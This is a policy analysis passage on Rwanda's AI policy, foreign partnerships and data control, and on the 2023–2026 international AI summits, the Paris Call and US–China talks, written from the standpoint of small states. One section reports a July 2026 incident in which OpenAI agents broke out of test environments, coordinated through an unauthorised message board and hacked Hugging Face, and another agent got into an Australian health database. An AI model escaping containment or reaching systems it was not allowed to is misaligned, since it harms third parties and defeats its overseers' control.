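The first five are mostly reasons why Rwanda might adopt AI too slowly. The ministry describes the sixth only in general terms and leaves the details to separate ethical guidelines. The published policy does not cover loss of control, military use or a foreign supplier cutting off access. Rwandan officials knew about the risk of losing control, because later in 2023 Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier models.

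Moses Mugisha argues in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026) that a country should train people to understand AI before it writes rules for it. Mugisha says skills make up about 70% of the substance of Rwanda's AI policy. In the published action plan, 21 of about 75 activities come under the skills heading, so the 70% probably includes the many workshops and training sessions elsewhere in the plan. The argument is sensible for a regulator with few specialists, but it is weaker once clinics and banks have started using AI systems.

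Rwanda has begun to write rules for AI. The ministry plans to revise the main technology law, which did not fully cover AI or cybersecurity, according to The New Times' *Rwanda set to integrate AI into ICT legal framework*. The National Bank of Rwanda's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management for Financial Institutions*, issued in June 2026, require banks to keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess high-risk ones before using them. The central bank's concerns include poor data, cyberattacks and models that become less accurate over time.

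On 8 June 2026 the cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency to promote AI adoption and investment and to govern AI, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026). An agency with both jobs may hesitate to stop a system it helped to launch. The report calls it the country's first institution dedicated to AI. This suggests that the Responsible AI Office never became a separate body, although the ministry had planned to open it in the policy's first year. The OECD lists that office as responsible for monitoring the policy and records no evaluation so far.

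### Projects and partners

| Date | Partner | Money | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Gates Foundation | $7.5 million, later raised to $17.5 million | A hub to put AI to work in health, farming and education |
| November 2025 | Anthropic and the training company ALX | Not disclosed | AI training for up to 2,000 teachers and some civil servants |
| January 2026 | OpenAI and the Gates Foundation | $50 million for several African countries | AI tools in 1,000 clinics and their communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda |
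| February 2026 | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Three years of work in health, education and government software |

The Gates-funded AI Scaling Hub is the largest of these projects with a published budget for Rwanda alone, at $17.5 million, or about $1.25 per Rwandan. In October 2025 the government expected to start work in 2026, according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). Plans include AI-assisted ultrasound, farming tools and a remote health service built with Irembo, the platform for government services. Tech in Africa reports that patients could reach the health service by text message, chat or voice. The text option matters because most Rwandans are offline.

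The February agreement was Anthropic's first with an African government to cover several sectors. The company will support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and deaths in childbirth, and work with government software developers. The partners have announced many plans but few results, so it is too early to say whether Rwandan patients or pupils are better off.

Rwanda's compute plans are at an earlier stage. The 2023 policy aimed for Rwanda to host a very large data centre for the whole continent, and its measure of success was a blueprint. Cassava Technologies, whose founder spoke at the Kigali summit, instead chose South Africa for its first large installation of Nvidia chips. Rwanda could afford a smaller installation. The hardware to run one copy of a large open-weight model would cost about a seventh of the Gates grant and draw roughly 0.1 megawatts. Engineers to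 run it might be harder to find than the money.

### Who holds the data and who can end the service

Rwanda's 2021 data protection law requires organisations to store personal data in the country unless the cyber security authority permits otherwise. The policy's action plan also calls for audits of foreign cloud providers. The law gives the government power over where records are stored, but a nurse who types a patient's symptoms into Claude normally sends them abroad.

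The government is also collecting and connecting more data itself. In May 2025 it launched a policy for sharing data among public agencies, backed by 10 billion francs (about $7 million). Its new digital identity system will store facial scans, fingerprints and iris scans. Connected records could help clinics find patients' histories quickly, but the security services could also use them to track down critics. Keeping data in Kigali protects Rwanda from foreign governments, but it may not protect citizens from this kind of surveillance. In 2021 Amnesty International and a group of news organisations reported that Rwandan authorities had selected more than 3,500 phone numbers as possible targets for the Pegasus spyware. The government denied using it.

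Foreign partners can end most of these services. The Gates Foundation could stop funding the hub, but the hub's host, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, is in Rwanda and could keep the staff and data if it found other money. Anthropic or the US government could cut off Claude. The June 2026 order came less than four months after the Rwandan agreement and made no exception for it, but teachers could still use older Claude models and probably lost little.

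Rwanda had already lost a much larger service. The British company Babylon Health launched Babyl, a telephone doctor service, there in 2016 and signed a ten-year agreement with the government in 2020. More than two million people registered, and the company later added AI to help sort patients by urgency. In 2023 Babylon collapsed and the Rwandan service closed, seven years before the agreement was due to end and without any involvement by the US government.

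### The Kigali declaration and its $60 billion fund

More than 2,000 delegates attended the Global AI Summit on Africa on 3 and 4 April 2025, according to C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025). The programme included remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An executive from the Emirati company G42 sat on a panel.

The Global AI Summit on Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 states as signatories, along with the African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance for digital development. The Rwandan ministry's newsletter gives the number of countries as 49. Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo are the only African UN members missing from the declaration's list. Rebels backed by Rwanda had captured Goma and Bukavu, two of Congo's largest eastern cities, earlier that year, which probably explains Congo's absence. Tanzania's absence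 is harder to explain, since its education minister was among the listed speakers.

The signatories promised shared data, regional data centres and training, and declared that a $60 billion Africa AI Fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money. The ministry later called this a pledge, but the declaration lists no contribution from any particular country. News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reported that nine months later the fund was still largely a plan, with no funding formula or public timetable, and that more than 20 African countries were in or near debt distress.

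Nobody appears to have announced a payment into the fund since. Smart Africa's board, which Kagame chairs, set up a council in November 2025 to lead the continent's AI work (35Nord, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council*, 2025), but News Ghana found two months later that the council's authority was still unclear. The Gates Foundation made a firmer commitment at the same summit, but its $7.5 million equals 1/8,000 of the proposed fund.

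Two later proposals are separate from the $60 billion. The African Development Bank wants to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 (*African AI initiative seeks to mobilise up to US$10 billion by 2035*, 2026). In November 2026 the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund as the anchor for a wider $50 billion (Whitehead, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front of the AI Race*, 2026). Adesina would have had less reason to propose a new fund if the Kigali fund were already paying for projects.

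### What Rwanda gets for going first

The policy's first national objective is to make Rwanda "Africa's AI Lab". A company can reach the whole health system through one ministry instead of negotiating separately for years, and can then show other governments what its product did there. In return, Rwanda hopes to get services earlier and on better terms than a poor country normally could.

The summit's organisers claimed that AI could add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. That is about the size of the African economy today, so it is hardly credible as a gain in annual output. The African Development Bank estimates that AI could add up to $1 trillion by 2035.

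Drone delivery provides better evidence. The American company Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016, before it had a comparable service anywhere else. Researchers later found that the hospitals it supplied let about two-thirds less blood expire. Zipline used its record in Rwanda to expand to other countries, and Rwanda kept the service. Zipline seems to differ from Babyl mainly in that it survived as a business, which is hard for a health ministry to predict.

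Critics object that Rwanda gives up autonomy and data for attention. The government does seek attention. The policy's action plan lists recognition as an AI leader as an output and measures it by Rwanda's place in an international ranking. An American lobbying firm distributed the summit's web page in Washington for the Rwanda Development Board. In July 2026 Kagame became co-chair of a UN-backed commission on AI with Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce (allAfrica's *Rwanda: Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation* (2026)).

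This attention had not brought much private money by early 2025. An African Union commissioner said that more than 83% of funding for African AI start-ups in the first quarter of that year went to Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt. One quarter is a short period, but allAfrica's *Rwanda: Early-Stage Startups Highlight Gaps New Ai Agency Could Solve* (2026) reported in August that Rwanda's new companies still complain of poor infrastructure and too few private customers.

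The government shares some of the critics' concern. In September 2026, Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva set out three questions for judging whether a country takes part in the AI economy or is merely a market for it (Whitehead, *'A Market, Not a Participant'*, 2026). Two weeks later, in another column, Mabuka asked who has final control of the AI tools and the data (allAfrica, *Rwanda: Who Has Ultimate Control of the Ai Tools We Are Using*, 2026).

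A more serious problem is that people might not report a failed test. Kagame won 99% of the vote in 2024, and Rwandan courts have jailed journalists and online commentators who criticised the government. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice to women in labour, a nurse might hesitate to criticise a project that the president had praised. A pilot with no reported failures is therefore weaker evidence in Rwanda than it would be in Jamaica, where newspapers could investigate freely.

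Rwanda, like Trinidad and Tobago, could use its contracts to reduce these risks. A company seeking its first African government customer has a particular reason to agree to an independent evaluation and let the results be published.

### Eastern Congo and the partnerships

Rwanda's security record attracts some partners. Kigali is safe and orderly, which helps it host conferences, and Rwandan troops have fought insurgents in Mozambique with financial support from the EU.

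The war in eastern Congo has damaged Rwanda's relations with Western governments. UN investigators found that thousands of Rwandan soldiers were fighting alongside the M23 rebels. Rwanda denies supporting the group and says it is defending itself against a militia in Congo with links to the 1994 genocide. After M23 took Goma and Bukavu, Britain paused some aid, Germany halted new aid commitments, and the EU and the United States imposed sanctions on Rwandan officials. Rwanda broke off relations with Belgium.

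Germany's decision is directly relevant to AI because its development agency, GIZ, had helped write Rwanda's AI policy. Companies and foundations seem to have been less troubled. The Kigali summit went ahead within weeks of the sanctions, and Anthropic signed its agreement two months after M23 captured another Congolese city, Uvira.

The US government could still stop American companies from serving Rwanda. The June order affected many countries that the US government had no complaint against, and it already has one against Rwanda. It also wants minerals from the region and has sponsored peace talks between Rwanda and Congo, so it may prefer to keep Rwanda's co-operation. If it changed its mind, Rwanda's health ministry could lose its AI tools because of the army's decisions.

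## Who attends the AI summits, who signs, and what it achieves

Governments have discussed AI at a series of summits since 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, about one in seven UN members, backed the declaration there, including Rwanda but not New Zealand. In 2026 the UN opened its own forum to every government, and France gathered a small group of states and companies in support of a text on safety.

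### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

| Meeting | How governments got in | Who signed or took part | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Invitation | 28 countries and the EU backed the declaration | Safety of frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Invitation | New Zealand joined the ministerial statement | Safety, with commitments from developers |
| Paris, February 2025 | Invitation | Australia, Canada and New Zealand signed; the United States and the United Kingdom refused | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
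| New Delhi, February 2026 | Invitation | Ministers from Norway and Canada used it to agree on possible joint work | Development and access |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | 111 participating countries were new to the subject, by the UN's count | Safety, human rights, capacity, transparency |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Invitation, then open for signature | Nine states on the Dutch government's list of 10 November; 18 by 23 November | Safety and incident reporting |

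A summit's host chooses the guests and has a large say in the subject. A select group largely drove the early meetings, according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*.

The summits' names changed along with their emphasis. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit, then France an AI Action Summit, and later India the AI Impact Summit, the first of the series in the Global South. UNDG's *Great Power, Greater Responsibility* records that President Emmanuel Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, convened the French summit together. At the Indian summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that a few wealthy countries or billionaires could not settle AI's future alone, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. He also warned that without investment many countries would be "logged out of the AI age", UN India reported.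 That warning is close to Rwanda's view of the main risk.

Safety returned to the top of the agenda in autumn 2026, mainly because of what AI agents had done. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a brief by the UN's scientific panel on a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

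That same day France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Five of the Council's fifteen members in 2026 (Bahrain, Denmark, Latvia, Liberia and Panama) have fewer than ten million people each, and they can vote but have no veto.

Leaders had also started to talk about AI at the General Assembly. The UN's technology envoy counted 135 who did, Global Issues reported, while the Center on International Cooperation gives a UN figure of 128 out of 194 statements, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Either count is roughly two-thirds of the speakers. This is good evidence that leaders were worried about AI but weak evidence that they were willing to act, because mentioning it in a speech does not commit a government to anything.

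### What the UN Dialogue opened up

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to every government, as well as companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its co-chairs came from Estonia and El Salvador (United Nations, 2026), both of which are small states under the Forum of Small States' population limit.

Guterres said in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* that every country had a seat at the table for the first time. He later said that 111 countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can hardly be literally true, because the Kigali declaration of 2025 lists 52 African states, and the General Assembly, where every member has a vote, had set up the Dialogue. The figure makes more sense as a count of countries left out of the smaller international AI groups, which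 would still be more than half of the UN's membership.

These countries also received evidence at the Dialogue that they could not have produced themselves. A panel of forty experts, who represent no government or company, presented its first report there. A ministry with no AI evaluators could read the same findings as the American and Chinese delegations.

Guterres's proposals at the opening included a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can reach, and a fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was a "rounding error" by comparison. More than 20 governments had already nominated centres for a network to share training and knowledge.

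If governments pay into the fund, it would be worth more to most small states than any statement of principles. But Africa's proposed $60 billion AI fund has progressed slowly, which is a reason for caution.

The Dialogue cannot impose rules. Officials described it as a complement to existing initiatives that would not centralise their work, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Its openness probably depends on this lack of power, because the United States would be much less likely to tolerate a forum in which 193 countries could vote on what American developers may release.

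### What attending costs a small ministry

The Dialogue shared its week in Geneva with two other large meetings, the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society, according to the research institute IISD. Holding the meetings together saves air fares, but a government needs several people in the city at once to cover them all. On the Dialogue's second day, the sessions on safe and trustworthy AI and on human rights ran at the same time, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so a country that sent one person had to miss one of them.

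Suppose a ministry has three people working on AI policy, and each meeting takes one of them a week to prepare for, a week to attend and a week to report back and follow up. In 2026 that person could have gone to New Delhi in February, Geneva in July, New York in September and Bridgetown in November. The four meetings would have taken twelve weeks, about a quarter of one person's working year, and $24,000 in fares and hotels at $6,000 a trip. The lost time probably matters more than the money, because the same person may also be writing the rules for buying AI systems.

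Joining by video is cheaper than travelling, and was possible at both the Paris and Bridgetown meetings in November. But remote participants miss the conversations around a summit, which are much of its value. The agreement between Norway and Canada came out of the New Delhi summit, and the Norwegian-Finnish call gained support fastest while leaders were in New York.

A small ministry should therefore probably send someone only when it wants something specific, such as a partner for testing or a contact at a developer who will answer in an emergency. Diplomats posted abroad can cover other meetings. Nearly every government has a mission in New York, where the Dialogue will meet next in May 2027, so the smallest states should find that session easier to attend. Neighbours can also share a representative. One specialist from the Caribbean Community could follow the safety session for all its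 members while another followed human rights, although the members would first have to agree on what the specialists should say.

Signing a declaration takes much less work than attending the summit, and a government can often sign afterwards. If the declaration contains commitments, the work comes later, in carrying them out. A promise to publish safety test results, for example, means little from a country that has no one to run the tests.

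### What the Paris Call commits anyone to

Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The number of states listed had reached 17 by 20 November and 18 by 23 November.

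Four of the nine states on the Dutch list have fewer than ten million people: Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone. Ten of the first 20 countries behind the Norwegian-Finnish call were also that small. Small states make up slightly more than half of the UN, so they are not heavily underrepresented in either coalition. But none of the nine on the Dutch list has fewer than 1.5 million people, and Sierra Leone is the only low-income country among them.

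OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the same text as the governments. This helps dependent states, which normally have no direct promise from the companies whose models they use. According to allAfrica, Guterres argued at Bridgetown that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people. If so, an agreement among governments alone would leave out some of the most important parties.

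However, the list of signatories has large gaps. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and when only their own staff use them. The Norwegian-Finnish call is less clear about internal use.

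The commitment on outside testing is much weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A Norwegian evaluator could not use this wording to get access that OpenAI does not already give.

The governments recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. A Barbadian bank hacked by an American company's AI agent would need such laws, but this recognition does not itself create them. The governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. A small state could usefully offer such a channel by itself, since an employee who distrusts the authorities at home might prefer to report a danger to another country, such as Finland.

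The published versions differ only on verification. Canada's version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas where results are urgently needed. The Dutch version and the host's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification. Without it, everyone else has to rely on a developer's claims about its own model, but none of the versions specifies who would check them.

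CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call is too weak, and the signatories set no common limits on risk. A developer that found its model could help someone build a biological weapon would not have broken any agreed limit. CeSIA's criticism is fair, but it applies less to incident reporting, because governments and companies can warn one another about an escaped AI agent without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

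### Switzerland as the next host

Switzerland is to host the next summit in the series. With about nine million people, it will be the first host under the Forum of Small States' population limit. Barbados is far smaller, but its special summit with the UN was separate from the series.

Switzerland is well qualified to host an AI summit. Geneva houses the UN's telecommunications agency and hosted the Global Dialogue, so most governments have diplomats there who know the subject. The country belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, which may make it easier for China to attend. It has also built a public language model, Apertus, which it could offer to other small states.

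A host's main power is over the guest list and the agenda. Switzerland could invite more of the countries that the early summits left out, or hold a session on what happens when a producer state withdraws a model. Most dependent states share that problem, and neither the Norwegian-Finnish call nor the Paris Call deals with it. A host has much less power over who signs. France, one of the largest economies in Europe, could not persuade the United States to sign in 2025 or 2026.

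### Military AI on a separate track

The UN Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI, as did the Bridgetown agenda. Governments instead discuss it at the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain and in long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons.

Support for the REAIM declarations fell by about 40% in February 2026, to 35 countries. The declarations are voluntary, so a small state gains little from signing unless the countries it fears also sign and keep their word. The drop is evidence against the hope that repeated summits will gradually build support, although the Norwegian-Finnish and Paris texts have both gained supporters.

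Like the Caribbean Community, Guterres wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. He told the Security Council on 24 November that today's wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Guterres told the Council that military AI was within the reach of states and non-state armed groups. A day earlier, in Bridgetown, he had said that the capacity to weaponise AI was concentrated in two countries and a few companies. Both statements can be true if he meant cheap targeting software in the first and the most advanced systems in the second. A treaty that most countries joined might slow the spread of cheap weapons to the gangs and hostile neighbours that small states face, even if the United States and China stayed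 out, but it would do much less to limit the most advanced systems.

### The case against steering from outside

Many of these meetings rest on the idea that states without frontier developers can still influence how AI develops. The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks they mostly cannot. Schwab and colleagues, in their study of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, set out his argument roughly as follows:

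1. The EU's AI Act, the leading attempt, has faltered. Governments have repeatedly delayed it, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically risky.
2. International agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a vital interest.
3. Europe could once regulate foreign technology with little resistance because few politicians elsewhere paid attention. They now pay a lot of attention to AI.
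4. Countries without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruption and get few of the profits, so their bargaining position is getting worse.

Leicht concludes that trying to restrain frontier development from outside was never very effective and is now counterproductive. He thinks these countries should concentrate on how AI is used at home.

The study's findings support much of this. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas it examined: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires a developer to evaluate its model. Almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on what it finds, so a government may learn that a model is dangerous and only be able to tell people.

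Prohibitions have a similar weakness, because they cover how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A law against using AI to hack a bank is enforced after someone has hacked the bank, whereas a limit on hacking ability would apply before the model is released.

These findings describe what governments have done so far. They do not prove that stronger laws would fail, because almost no government outside the EU has tried them. Schwab and colleagues accept that none of these states can write a treaty that restrains frontier developers, but think they can still build the practical machinery around international agreements and close many gaps in their own laws without waiting for a treaty.

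Chatham House researchers, whose work the study also discusses, are pessimistic for other reasons. They argue that private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry rules out binding commitments, and international institutions cannot enforce anything. They expect real coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. The escape of AI agents in autumn 2026 fits this view fairly well. It led to a rush of meetings and new texts but no binding commitments, perhaps because the damage was limited.

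### Market access, shared testing and the agenda

The strongest reply to Leicht is that governments can set conditions on access to their markets. EU law already requires developers to evaluate the most capable models they sell in the EU. Macron's proposal to tie market entry to the Paris Call's principles would go further.

Small states that belong to the EU have some control over its rules. Fifteen of the 27 members have fewer than ten million people, and together they have only about 14% of the EU's population. Most EU laws need the support of at least 15 governments representing 65% of the population, so the small members could together block a law but not pass one. They rarely vote as a group.

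Small states outside the EU benefit from European rules only if those rules change the model itself. According to the study, this may happen with frontier models, but only if Europe specifies its requirements early enough. The delays Leicht points to therefore weaken protection in Barbados and Singapore as well as in Estonia.

Small states need less political power to take part in shared AI testing than to influence summit agreements. The Paris Call recognises the role of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government testing bodies compare methods. In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise in which members tested models in ten languages. An American developer has little commercial reason to check how its safeguards work in Malay or Swahili, so the network could find problems the developer missed.

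Test results can also influence companies that have no legal duty to act on them. The study cites a view that voluntary promises may develop into common tests, then into standards that buyers expect. If hospitals and insurers in thirty countries asked for the same test, a developer might treat it as a routine part of doing business. This has not yet happened with frontier models. It also depends on developers giving evaluators access, which they can refuse.

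Agenda-setting is the easiest kind of influence to observe. Norway and Finland launched their call on 21 September. The Paris text of 9 November, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, names the call and treats it as groundwork. The UN's technology envoy then cited both texts as momentum for the Bridgetown summit. Norway and Finland, which together have fewer than twelve million people, had helped to put control of frontier models on the agenda of three later discussions, including the signatories' own meeting in October.

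It is much harder to tell whether the agenda changed what developers do. The companies were already under pressure from the July incident and from their own staff, and they may have signed in Paris because the promises required little of them. A better sign of influence would be a developer delaying a model or opening it to a new evaluator because of the call, but no one has yet pointed to such a case.

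#### Small coalitions with something to trade

*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues that countries should take another route and form small groups around the parts of the AI supply chain they already control. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for advanced chips. Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of China's silicon, although China is the largest producer of the raw material. French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each contribute a different part to chips that move data with light.

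A group like this could discourage coercion, because cutting off one member would also disrupt the others' products. But this leverage can weaken, because a threat to withhold a product gives customers a reason to reduce their dependence on it. Liu gives the example of Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers.

The theory is more useful to the Netherlands or Sweden than to most small states. Barbados and Rwanda control no part of the supply chain that others would struggle to replace. Even ASML gives the Netherlands less freedom than it seems to, because its machines contain American technology and the United States has pressed the Dutch government to restrict their sale to China.

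Countries without such an asset can still gain from working together on defence. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger together. A shared warning about a software flaw helps every country in the group and doesn't require any producer state's agreement.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two producer states, the United States and China, have begun to deal with each other directly. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation calls the result a narrow deal.

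Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Without a text, other governments cannot tell what the two leaders promised or complain if either breaks the promise.

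The United States accepts talks of this kind more readily than UN rules. At the September Security Council meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position. Major powers have increasingly bypassed the UN on other issues too, according to CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026).

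Small states could gain a lot from these talks without attending them. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, a quick explanation might prevent a conflict that would harm Singapore more than most countries. But the American and Chinese governments will decide which incidents count, and Estonia or New Zealand would get a warning only if one of those governments chose to pass it on. Singapore's proposed reporting pilot would partly fill that gap by letting members share the incidents that their own hospitals, banks and ministries notice.

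The talks could also reduce access to AI. Both governments have reasons to keep the most dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, so they might agree to stop their companies from publishing the weights of such models. That could make small states safer from cyberattacks. But open-weight models are also their main fallback if a hosted model disappears, and they would lose future versions without having had any part in the decision.
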